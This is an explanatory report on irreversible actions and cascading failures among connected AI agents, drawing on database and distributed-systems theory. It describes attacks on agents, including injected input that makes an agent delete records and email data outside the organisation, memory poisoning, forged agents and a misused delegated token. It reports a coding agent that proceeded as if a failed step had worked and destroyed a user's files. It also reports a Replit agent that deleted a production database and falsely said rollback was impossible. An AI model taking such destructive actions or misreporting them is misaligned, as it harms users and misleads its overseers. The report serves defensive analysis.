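# Irreversible actions and cascading failures in connected AI agents

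## What connected AI agents are and how one agent's mistake reaches other systems

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. It plans, acts on outside systems, observes the result and continues. With the right access, an agent can write to a database, pay a supplier, send an email or reconfigure a server. Each of these is a side effect, a change outside the agent's working memory. Agents are connected when other agents or programs act on those side effects. A mistake does little harm if someone corrects it before anything else depends on it. It does more harm once other systems have acted on it, and more still if some of those later actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them with acceptable effort and expense and in time to matter.

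Organisations are rapidly deploying agents, both internally and in dealings with customers, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August report for the Australian government. The agents process documents, answer customer queries and develop production code, and some are starting to interact with other organisations' agents. About a year earlier, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same team, described organisations only as "starting to adopt" agents. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, notes in AIVSS, its scoring system for agent risks, that industry, standards bodies and researchers have no agreed definition of agentic AI. Two surveys could therefore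 count quite different things, which would make a single adoption percentage hard to interpret.

### How an agent acts

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a refund tool with an order number and an amount. Software around the model, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, carries out the call and feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to plan its next step. Other software, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services.

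This loop separates an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow because it lets the agent change strategy when its first attempt fails. It also lets errors persist, since each plan rests on earlier results. In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on agent reliability, Xing and Lin (2025) note that a small misreading early in a long task can grow into a failure without the user knowing.

An agent's permissions determine what its tool calls can change. A payment service or a database checks the credential that comes with a call, such as a password or a digital token, but not the reasoning behind the call. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on agent risks, describes an agent with a tool that accepts plain-language commands, such as a request to clean out old items and summarise them. An attacker's input leads the agent to class valid records as old. The agent deletes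 them, then sends the summary and the affected data outside the organisation through an email tool that it also has permission to use. Every call is within policy, so the check does not stop the agent. The same calls would also pass if the agent misclassified the records by mistake, without an attacker.

The harness can add approval checkpoints, where a person must accept an action before the agent takes it. These checkpoints help set the agent's autonomy, which is how much it can choose and do on its own.

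An agent's short-term memory is its context window, the text that the model receives at each step. Its long-term memory is stored outside the model as summaries of past work, saved facts, and cached results. An error in long-term memory can outlast the task that produced it. In an attack on Google's Gemini that Sotiropoulos describes, planted text entered the long-term memory and was still producing wrong answers weeks later. Agents that read from the same long-term memory are also connected through it.

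### An invented example: the returns agent

An online retailer, invented for this example, runs four agents. The returns agent inspects returned goods and records whether each batch is defective. It wrongly records a sound batch as defective. Because of that record, a second agent refunds everyone who bought from the batch, a third orders replacement stock from the supplier's agent, and a fourth emails the customers to say the product is faulty.

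A clerk who notices the error can correct the record in a second, but that does not recover the payments, cancel the order or recall the messages sent to customers. The retailer can ask for the money back, negotiate with the supplier and send an apology, but each of these takes further work and may fail. Some of the effects are much easier to reverse than others.

The refund, purchasing and email agents all work as their designers intended, so testing them one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Their example is an HR agent that processes new hires and has to coordinate with IT agents that open accounts and finance agents that set up payroll. In that arrangement, a false entry about a new employee could lead to a working login and a salary.

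The retailer can halt its own four agents and inspect their logs, but it cannot do either with the supplier's agent, because another company runs it. By the time the clerk has corrected the record, that agent may have reserved a lorry or placed orders of its own.

### Four routes from one system to another

An agent's output can become another system's input through a message, a shared record, a triggered automation or a delegated credential.

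Messages are the most visible of these routes. The retailer's purchasing agent sends an order to the supplier's agent, perhaps through a standard protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A). Much of the security work on this route concerns forgery. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description, so that other agents send it their coordination messages and the attacker can read or alter them. Authentication helps against that attack, but it doesn't catch the retailer's mistaken order, which is genuine and properly signed. OWASP calls this kind of error hallucination propagation, where one agent's false output enters other agents as legitimate input.

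An agent can write to a shared record without knowing which systems will read it. When the returns agent changes one field in a database, any number of systems may depend on that field, now or later. OWASP warns that a corrupted knowledge base can mislead every agent that relies on it, but Xing and Lin recommend shared memory to make agents behave more consistently, because agents that retrieve from the same store start from the same facts. These positions are compatible because a shared store makes agents agree on whatever it contains. If the content is false, the store also removes the disagreement that might have exposed the error.

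Triggered automations are rules that start a program when a specified event occurs. For example, a rule might start a refund job when a batch becomes defective. The program may be another agent or an ordinary script. Commercial services such as Zapier and Power Automate link business applications in this way. Someone approves the link when it is set up, possibly years before a given action, and the actions it triggers then run without individual approval. OWASP notes that a compromised agent can use such pre-authorised links to trigger actions across several business units.

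Automated systems can also make a fault worse as they pass it on. In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, a compromised customer service agent introduces corrupted data that the downstream loan and fraud-detection agents cannot validate. These agents treat the errors as temporary and retry. The retries multiply until they overwhelm the core systems and fraudulent transactions get past the safeguards.

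A delegated credential gives the receiving agent authority, whereas messages, records and triggers give it only information. The agent can therefore do more in response to a bad input. Sotiropoulos describes a programming assistant with a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that hosts software code. During a handoff, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have had fewer rights. A crafted request to that second agent can then delete a private repository or make it public. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. A simpler version of the problem arises when several agents share one service account for convenience, because whoever compromises one agent then controls the identity they all use. At the invented retailer, the email agent sends through the customer service department's own account,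 so the false notice reaches customers from an address they have reason to trust.

These routes often combine, and closing one would leave the others open. The false defect status passes through a shared record, a trigger starts the refunds, a message carries the order to the supplier, and a borrowed account makes the email more convincing.

### What counts as a cascade

A cascade is a failure in which one component's fault causes faults in others. When a line or transformer in a power grid fails, its load shifts to neighbouring equipment, which may then overload and fail too. In the Italian blackout of 2003, the failure spread beyond the grid to railways, hospitals, financial services and telecommunications. The loss of communications then impaired the systems for managing the grid, which made the original failure worse.

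The definition requires one failure to cause another. Components that fail together because they share a defect are an example of common-cause failure. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues discuss a version of this called "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. If the retailer ran the same returns agent in two warehouses and both copies misjudged the same kind of scratch, it would have two wrong records, but neither would have caused the other.

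The comparison with power grids has limits, because operators can see when an overloaded line trips, whereas an agent that receives a false record usually keeps working. The retailer's refund agent, for example, would log a series of successful payments. A fault can also start outside the agents. Xing and Lin, who apply the research on grids to AI systems, place agents on top of other layers, including hardware, system software, data and models. Cascades can run between agents or between layers, and they think cascades are more likely to spread upward, since the upper layers depend on the lower ones.

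For agents specifically, the most widely cited definition comes from the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, 2025), a list of critical security risks that OWASP developed with more than 100 industry experts and published on 9 December 2025. In the release-candidate wording, which Sotiropoulos presented as the list's co-lead, entry ASI08, "Cascading Failures", covers a single fault or malicious event that "propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". The definition applies however the fault began, which might be with an attack, a software bug or a misjudgement like that of the returns agent. Several other entries deal with origins, such as ASI01 for hijacked goals and ASI06 for poisoned memory.

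The distinction matters when someone has to classify an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, uses the OWASP entries as an index and applies ASI08 where a fault propagates beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet". A record can have several codes, and 350 of the 451 records within OWASP's scope do. One incident can therefore have a code for how it began and ASI08 for how it spread.

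OWASP uses the term "cascading failures" inconsistently. Its AIVSS document defines them as the effects of "a security compromise in one AI agent", which would exclude the retailer's case because it involves no attacker. But the document also lists accidental hallucinations among the risks, along with "harmful collaboration", where agents that each follow safe and valid instructions produce a destructive result together. The ASI08 wording is the better guide here because it covers all of these.

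It is less clear how much evidence supported the entry when it was released. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that the ten risks are "not theoretical". They name a real case for six of the entries, but for ASI08 they refer only to false signals that cascaded through automated pipelines. The later slides give a hypothetical example in which a detection agent misreads harmless traffic as a coordinated attack, the defence agents downstream accept the alert as authoritative, and their automated playbooks shut down or isolate healthy parts of the network. The mechanism is plausible, but the example provides little evidence of how often such failures happen.

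It is also uncertain how much of this is new. Adversa AI, a security company, somewhat overstates the contrast when it argues that errors in traditional software usually stay local, while agents delegate without step-by-step human checks and act far faster than people can react. In December 2012, a faulty update to load-balancing software cut about 40% of Gmail's service worldwide for 18 minutes, with no agent involved. Adversa's more persuasive point is that agents form links to new tools, data sources and other agents while they are running. Engineers can map a conventional pipeline before they switch it on, but a map of these agents' links may be out of date within hours.

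Whether a wrong record spreads also depends on how long it goes uncorrected. According to Reid and colleagues, agents do best in software engineering because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work is harder because a qualified person has to assess the result. The retailer's record is more like legal work, since no automatic test catches a sound batch labelled "defective".

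The same mistake could have ended differently. If the refund agent paid only at midnight and a clerk reviewed all status changes each evening, the clerk would correct the mistake before any money moved. If the purchasing agent compared each order with a physical stock count, it might never contact the supplier. The returns agent would be equally wrong in both cases. The question is when such a mistake stays local, when it spreads into actions nobody can reverse, and what controls an agent needs as a result. This includes whether an agent that pays suppliers needs stricter controls than one that only drafts text.

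## What makes an action irreversible

The clerk at the invented retailer could correct the batch record in a second but could not recall the emails. Database engineers were dealing with this difference decades before AI agents existed. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that a system either completes or abandons as a whole. To abandon a transaction halfway, the system has to undo the actions it has already taken, so Gray sorted actions by whether the system can undo them.

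### Gray's three classes

Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions are ordinary database changes, which the system must be able to undo, so it logs both the old and new values and can restore the old one. Real actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. He illustrates the difference with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string served as a log that let Theseus reverse his journey but not his killing of the Minotaur.

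Gray's rule is that a system must hold back every real action until the transaction commits, when its effects become durable and the system can no longer abandon it. Until then, the system only logs the intended action, numbering each entry so that a restart after a crash does not dispense the same cash twice. The retailer's refund agent would therefore record that a refund was due and pay it only once the inspection was final. This helps when a transaction fails partway, but not when it completes on false information, as it would have with the returns agent's wrong record.

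Gray also counts the commit itself as a real action. A database change is protected only until it is committed. After that it cannot be withdrawn, and the only remedy is a further, "compensating" transaction, as when an employer who has underpaid someone sends the rest. An agent may never get the chance to roll back a change before it is committed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a common small database. The tool committed each change before it returned a result, so a rollback command sent afterwards had nothing to undo. A second write could restore the old values, but only because the test software had saved them beforehand.

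### Degrees of irreversibility

One of Gray's examples does not fit his classes of actions well. A travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel for a customer, who then cancels the trip. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, so the travel agent cannot abort it but can cancel it.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agent actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, "compensable" ones and irreversible ones. Booking a ticket is compensable because the buyer can cancel it for a fee. They argue that a better model cannot lower the cost of undoing what an agent has already done, and that only changing the tools or moving irreversible steps later in the workflow can. This conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is useful because it means that better models alone will not solve the problem.

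Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. The examples here come from the invented retailer.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, when no outsider has seen the change | Editing an internal note that has a version history |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Cancelling a supply order for a fixed fee |
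| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a login that only an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Emailing customers' addresses to a stranger |

Even five classes are a simplification, because an action can move between them, for example as time passes. A payer can often cancel a payment before it settles (before the money finally changes hands), but Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls before they run, includes such deadlines in a score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse gets its full weight. An action reversible only under some condition, such as a deadline, gets its full weight while the condition holds and zero afterwards. If compensation loses something, the score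 falls in proportion to the loss, so a full weight of 1 and a loss of 0.2 give 0.8.

Cost also varies by degree. The retailer could pursue a customer for a mistaken €5 refund, but an hour of staff time would cost more. Whether the refund is irreversible depends partly on what the retailer considers worth paying. Neil Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Any definition that includes acceptable cost is partly a value judgement, so two careful people can classify the same action differently.

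Ownership matters because the party that made the mistake may not control the state that needs repair. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restoration: the party has a full record of the earlier state, it already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The retailer's log of its order to the supplier meets only the first condition.

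Finally, someone has to notice the error while it can still be undone. A recycle bin that empties after 30 days doesn't help someone who finds it on day 31. The agent may be a poor judge of its own work. Jack Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a Google coding agent that tried to create a folder, failed, and proceeded as if it had succeeded. It then tried to move a user's files there one by one, which destroyed them, and took the empty original folder as a sign that the job was done. Agents can also mistake reversible damage for permanent damage. After a Replit agent deleted a production database, it told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but the owner tried one and it worked.

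### Hard cases

A deletion is usually easy to reverse if the backup is complete and somebody has the right to restore it, but restoring it can erase work done since the backup was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved original. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the original, the agent's edit and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both writers had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

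A deletion that also removes the backup is irreversible unless another copy happens to survive. The same command may be reversible or irreversible, depending on whether the agent's credential also allowed it to delete the backup.

A disclosed secret is harder to classify. Restoring a backup doesn't help, because the recipient still knows the secret. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, and they don't let deployers lower that class. This seems too strict for some secrets. Although a leaked medical history can't be replaced, a company can replace a leaked password in minutes, and the leak does no further harm if nobody has used the password before then.

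The publisher of a faulty software package can withdraw it and release a corrected version, but neither step removes the copies that other people have installed. Withdrawing the package fully solves the problem only if nobody has downloaded it yet. Automated systems may fetch a popular package soon after release, so the publisher can have little time to withdraw it and may not know when the first download has happened.

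The sources disagree about how to classify an email that its recipient has read. Vanlightly points out that nobody can unread it, and Waghmare and Sufi would class it as R4. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. They differ over which effect counts. If the retailer's email falsely calls a product faulty, a correction may prevent harm to customers who read it before they act. If the email contains another customer's home address, a correction cannot undo the disclosure. The class therefore depends on the email's content as well as the tool that sends it.

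### Why approval does not make an action reversible

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, explain why approving an agent's action is separate from being able to undo it, although organisations often rely on a person's approval to make actions safe. They rate an agent's autonomy on one five-level scale and its agency, meaning what it can perceive and affect, on another. Reversibility belongs to the agency scale, where level 4 covers changes that are easy to undo, such as a pending case note, and level 5 covers changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission to an authority.

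In their view, whether anyone can undo an action depends on what the tool does and what a rollback would take in practice, not on who authorised it. Approval can make a mistake less likely, but it does not help undo one. Customers would still have read the retailer's false notice if a manager had approved it.

The tool alone does not determine how hard an action is to undo. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text, then reopened them with each browser's own command. Plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor did not come back in any of them. The test methods differed between browsers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, "close tab" cannot be classed as always reversible or always irreversible. Whether an action can be undone also depends on its setting, including backups, deadlines and access rights, but not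 on whether someone approved it.

### How small steps add up

Judging actions one at a time can miss a loss that no single action causes. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, describes this as failure F4, "Commitment Irreversibility", in which minor tool calls, each separately authorised, together have an effect that cannot be undone.

Suppose one of the retailer's agents deletes an old backup on Monday to save space. This does no harm while the original data exist. On Tuesday, another agent deletes the original, believing there is still a backup. Either deletion would have been reversible without the other, and a reviewer who saw only one could reasonably have approved it.

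Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1, the system adds up the scores, and the agent must pause for a person's authorisation when the total reaches a limit set by the commander. In an illustrative scenario with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group limit can stop the drones before each has used up its own budget.

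A simple sum is a crude measure, though. If each of the retailer's two deletions scores 0.1, the total is only 0.2, even though the data are permanently lost. Fifty unrelated small edits scoring 0.1 each would use up a budget of 5 and stop the agent unnecessarily. Each action's score would have to depend on what had already happened.

Waghmare and Sufi have a rule of this kind for disclosure. Once an agent has read data in a session, their software assigns R4 to any later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of these, they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the rule would have required approval for that action every time. A simpler rule, based on whether a call reads or writes, would have required approval in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the disclosure rule added nine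 approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. However, all 11 additional catches come from treating a web page fetch as a possible way for data to leak, so the result depends heavily on that choice.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a separate reason for caution about irreversible choices, which applies even to someone who does not mind risk. A person who will know more later cannot use that knowledge if they make an irreversible choice now. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this argument for decisions about the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out using two periods and a piece of land that its owner can develop in either period but can never restore.

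The same structure fits an agent that can delete an archive of inspection photographs today or in a month. Deleting it today saves €10 in storage during the first month and €40 after that. There is a 30% chance that the retailer faces a dispute with a supplier, and it will know by the end of the month. The archive is worth €100 if there is a dispute and nothing otherwise.

| Choice | Dispute (30%) | No dispute (70%) | Expected value |
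|---|---|---|---|
| Delete today | €50 | €50 | €50 |
| Keep permanently | €100 | €0 | €30 |
| Keep for a month, then decide | €100 | €40 | €58 |

Waiting is the best choice. A planner who works only with averages would miss this. On average, the archive is worth €30 after the first month, and deleting it then would save €40. The planner would therefore value keeping it for now at €40, which is less than the €50 from deleting it today. Fisher defines option value as the difference between the two ways of valuing the decision to keep it:

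E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]) = €58 − €40 = €18

Here E is the expected value, and both choices refer to the second period. The result is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it and choose as before. In this example, €18 is also the largest first-month saving worth giving up to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments, which gives €58 − €50 = €8. The two figures measure different things, but both support waiting.

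A backup would make deleting the archive today better than waiting. If the retailer could restore it for €20 in the event of a dispute, the expected value of deleting today would be €10 + 0.3 × €80 + 0.7 × €40 = €62, which is higher than the value of waiting. Deleting today remains better as long as restoration costs less than about €33. An agent can therefore act sooner and more safely when its actions are cheap to reverse.

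The argument for waiting fails if the delay brings no new information, as the OECD notes. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's example is climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable costs but allows irreversible warming. An agent that hesitates to block a stolen payment card faces a similar tradeoff.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The most direct measurement of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. It found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

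The figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Anthropic's model Claude made these judgements by looking at each call with the instructions and conversation that came before it. It could not see how calls from the same agent fitted together, so it would have missed a loss like the one from the retailer's two deletions. Claude also could not tell whether a call was real or part of a test, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data to check.

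The 0.8% figure is also a share of calls, not of tasks. Nearly half the sample was software engineering, where a single task can involve many file edits, and this lowers the percentage. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of including at least one irreversible call. But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would have none and some would have several.

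In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied public tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Tools that modify something outside the agent rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This shows that agents are increasingly able to act, but not that they take more irreversible actions, because Stein estimated usage from downloads and the category includes file edits that are easy to reverse.

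Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 MCP tools and put 115 of them, or 21%, in R4. The labels are AI-assisted drafts, and the percentage gives rarely used tools the same weight as popular ones. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Anthropic's percentage could also change with the definition, since Zhai and colleagues would class Anthropic's example, the email to a customer, as compensable.

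## How coupling turns a reversible action into an irreversible one

A class such as R1 or R4 describes what it would take to undo one action on its own. By that measure the returns agent's mistake is minor, but correcting the record does not undo what other agents have already done because of the mistake. An action is fully reversible only if everything other systems have done because of it is reversible too.

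Coupling determines how long that condition lasts. Two systems are tightly coupled if one acts on the other's output without an independent check or a delay. Tighter coupling shortens the time before an easily corrected record has consequences that nobody can correct. Database engineers worked out the details for programs that share data, and researchers in distributed systems did the same for programs that exchange messages.

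### Dirty reads and cascading rollback

Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987) explain the database version in the opening chapter of their textbook, *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems*. When a system abandons, or aborts, a transaction, it has to remove both the values the transaction wrote and their effects on any other transaction that read them. The book's example uses two stored values, x and y, both initially 1.

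1. Transaction T1 changes x to 2.
2. Transaction T2 reads x and gets 2.
3. T2 changes y to 3.
4. T1 aborts.

The system sets x back to 1. T2 relied on the value that this undoes, so the system must also abort T2 and set y back to 1. Step 2 is a dirty read, which is a read of a value whose writer has not yet committed. The forced abort of T2 is a cascading rollback. If a third transaction had read T2's value of y, it would have to abort too, as would any transaction that read what it wrote, and the rule sets no limit on how long this chain can get.

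Now suppose T2 commits just before T1 aborts. The system can leave T2 alone, so that y is based on a false value of x, or it can abort T2 and break the guarantee that committed changes are permanent. The textbook concludes, "Either way we are doomed." T1's change to x remained easy to reverse, but T2's commit, which T1 could not control, made a full repair impossible.

### Recoverable, cascade-avoiding and strict schedules

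A schedule, which Bernstein and colleagues call an execution, is the order in which a system carries out the steps of several transactions. They define three rules for schedules, each stricter than the last.

| Schedule | What T2 must wait for | What happens if T1 aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | T2 may read T1's value early, but cannot commit until T1 has committed | The system can still abort T2, at the cost of T2's work |
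| Cascade-avoiding | T2 cannot read the value until T1 has committed or aborted | No other transaction has to abort |
| Strict | T2 can neither read nor overwrite the value until T1 has committed or aborted | The system can put back the value it saved before T1's change |

The ban on overwriting deals with a problem that can arise even when no transaction reads a bad value. Suppose x starts at 1, T1 changes it to 2, T2 changes it to 3 without reading it, and T1 aborts. Restoring the value saved before T1's change, which is 1, would erase T2's work, so x should stay at 3. If T2 then aborts too, x should return to 1, but the value saved before T2's change is 2, which came from the aborted T1. Waghmare and Sufi's file restoration, which erased a second writer's paragraph, failed in much the same way.

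The invented retailer could treat an inspection as an open transaction until the clerk confirms it. Under the recoverable rule, the refund agent could calculate refunds from the provisional status but not pay them. The cascade-avoiding rule would hide the status from the refund agent until the clerk confirmed it. A strict schedule would also stop other agents from overwriting the record in the meantime. Each rule adds safety by making someone wait, which becomes a problem when a transaction lasts until a clerk is free rather than milliseconds.

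The rules give no protection if the retailer counts the inspection as committed too early. If the status becomes final as soon as the database saves it, every later read is of a committed value. The schedule can then be strict and a false status will still spread, because a commit only means that the system will keep a value, whether or not it is true. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) describe almost the same case in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*. A stock control program cannot guard against data that is valid but incorrect, so it cannot ensure that its records match the actual stock. They also warn that when an error goes undetected, damage has time to spread through a system and beyond it.

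### The domino effect

Programs that exchange messages face a further difficulty because each may save its state at a different time. Brian Randell named this problem in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975). In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, Randell and Xu (2025) explain that a single error can cause several interacting processes to lose all ability to recover if they have not coordinated their recovery.

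*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes how undoing one process's work can force another to undo its own. A process saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state that it can return to after a failure. If it returns to a checkpoint from before it sent a message, the receiver must also go back to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver would hold a message that, according to the sender's restored state, was never sent. The receiver may have sent messages of its own after that point, and those become invalid too.

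Suppose the retailer has a stock agent that saves its state at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and a purchasing agent that saves at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:30. Between saves, they exchange messages that arrive immediately. At 11:30 the stock agent fails.

| Step | Rollback | Message that becomes invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock agent returns to 11:00 | Its 11:10 message to purchasing |
| 2 | Purchasing agent returns to 10:30 | Its 10:45 message to stock |
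| 3 | Stock agent returns to 10:00 | Its 10:15 message to purchasing |
| 4 | Purchasing agent returns to 9:30 | Its 9:45 message to stock |
| 5 | Stock agent returns to 9:00 | Its 9:15 message to purchasing |
| 6 | Purchasing agent returns to 9:00 | None |

Both agents lose the whole morning's work, although each saved its state regularly and only one of them failed. If they had taken a joint checkpoint at 11:00, with no message in transit, they would have lost half an hour. Elnozahy and colleagues call the most recent set of mutually consistent checkpoints the "recovery line", which in this example never moved past 9:00.

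Randell's solution was the "conversation", in which interacting processes save their states on entry, communicate only with one another while inside, and leave together once each has passed a test of its results. This limits how far a rollback can spread, but it requires every participant to accept the same boundary. That is realistic for the retailer's own agents, but the supplier would have little reason to let another company's failure reset its systems.

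### The output commit problem

Even a perfectly coordinated rollback cannot undo effects outside the system. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a printer, which cannot reverse the printing of a character. Before the system sends a message to anything outside it that cannot roll back, it must ensure that it will never have to roll back the state that produced the message. This is the output commit problem. Gray's rule for real actions dealt with it within a single transaction. When processes exchange messages, however, the state behind an outgoing message may depend on several of them, including some that have not yet saved their work.

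The usual solution is to save before releasing the message. Some events, such as a user's input or the order in which messages arrive, could turn out differently if a process ran again. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) state in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* that each process must save the result of every such event that contributed to the output. Otherwise a program might print "heads", crash, run again and print "tails", which no correct run would do. Saving first delays each message somewhat.

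Saving a program's state protects against a crash, but it can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a program corrupts its memory, prints a line and then crashes. The program must save its state before printing to keep the printed line consistent with what follows. But that saved state either contains the corruption or inevitably leads back to it, so the program can't escape the fault by restarting from there.

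Lowell and colleagues tested how often this happens by planting seven kinds of fault in a text editor and a database program, with about 50 crashes for each kind. The editor had saved its state after the fault took effect in 37% of crashes, and the database program in 33%. They combined these results with earlier studies, in which 85–95% of application bugs would recur on every run however far the program was rolled back, and estimated that the two requirements conflict in about 90% of application crashes. They concede that applying bug statistics from other software to these two programs is "somewhat questionable", and the percentage would not carry over to agents.

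The conflict itself still applies here. Even if the refund agent saves its state before each payment, the saved state will include the false status. Output commit makes the payment consistent with the retailer's records but doesn't make it correct. Nothing crashes, either, so nothing prompts a recovery. In the fault-planting tests, 7–9% of runs kept going and produced wrong output, and these runs resemble the retailer's case more closely than the crashes do.

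### The returns example as a timeline

The same reasoning gives a deadline for correcting the returns agent's record. Suppose the agents work with short delays. Each effect in the diagram depends on the ones to its left.

```
false record ──┬── email draft ──── notices sent
    9:00       │      9:05             9:30
               │
               ├── order draft ──── order sent ──── lorry booked
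               │      9:05            10:00            10:20
               │
               └── refund queue ─── refunds settle
                      9:05            12:00
```

The table shows what the clerk can still do at each point. The supplier accepts cancellations for a small fee until its agent books a lorry.

| From | Latest event | What a correction can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The returns agent saves the false record | Correcting the record restores everything |
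| 9:05 | Three agents read it and prepare their work | Correcting the record and deleting the three pending items restores everything |
| 9:30 | Customers receive the notices | The order and refunds can still be stopped, but the notices need a second email |
| 10:00 | The supplier receives the order | The retailer can cancel the order for a fee and stop the refunds |
| 10:20 | The supplier's agent books a lorry | The retailer can stop only the refunds |
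| 12:00 | The refunds settle | The retailer has to ask customers for the money back |

Correcting the record restores the earlier state only until 9:05. The agents started work when the status changed to "defective", and no rule deletes that work when the status changes back. Between 9:05 and 9:30 the clerk can still restore the earlier state, but must also find and delete all three pending items. After 9:30 nobody can restore it, although the record is as easy to edit as before.

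This deadline has a simple form. Let t be the moment at which an effect becomes irreversible, or infinity if it never does. For an action a with direct and indirect dependents d₁ to dₙ, the last moment for a full repair is:

T(a) = min{t(a), t(d₁), …, t(dₙ)}

For the false record, the deadline is min{∞, 9:30, 10:20, 12:00} = 9:30. The record's own value is ∞ because its version history lasts indefinitely. The whole group has the same deadline as the dependent that becomes irreversible first.

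Delaying the other effects can reduce the loss without moving the deadline. If the refunds settled at midnight instead of noon, a clerk who noticed the error in the afternoon could save the money, but the notices would still have gone out at 9:30. If the email agent waited until 17:00, the deadline would move to 10:20. It would then depend on when the supplier's agent books its lorries, which the retailer might not know.

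The formula also shows that removing a delay leaves less time to undo a mistake. If the email agent sent its notices at 9:05 instead of preparing drafts, the clerk would have five minutes rather than thirty. The returns agent's mistake would become irreversible 25 minutes earlier, even though neither the agent nor its tool had changed.

### Dependencies that nobody records

Using such a graph requires knowing what is in it. A database can record which transaction read which value because every read passes through it. Bernstein and colleagues therefore require transactions to communicate only through the database, including any messages between them. They also describe how this requirement can fail when a user reads one transaction's result on a terminal, makes a decision, and types something into a second transaction. If the first transaction then aborts, the second should too, but the database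 contains no link between them.

Their remedy is to hold back the output until the first transaction commits. This fails when the transaction needs an answer from the user halfway through, because the user cannot answer a question the system has not displayed. This was an exception in 1987, but agents routinely work this way, exchanging questions, summaries and suggestions in ordinary language and acting on the replies. If the returns agent writes in a weekly summary that the supplier's quality is declining, another agent may choose a different supplier a month later, and correcting the batch record will not lead anyone to that decision.

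*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) applies database theory to agents that share a data store. In Khan's model, an agent reads from the store, generates a plan, and writes the result. Generating the plan takes seconds or minutes, and the data can change in the meantime. In a constructed example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June, although no component has malfunctioned. Khan calls this "stale generation". In a related anomaly, "phantom tool", another process removes a tool after an agent has chosen it but before the agent uses it.

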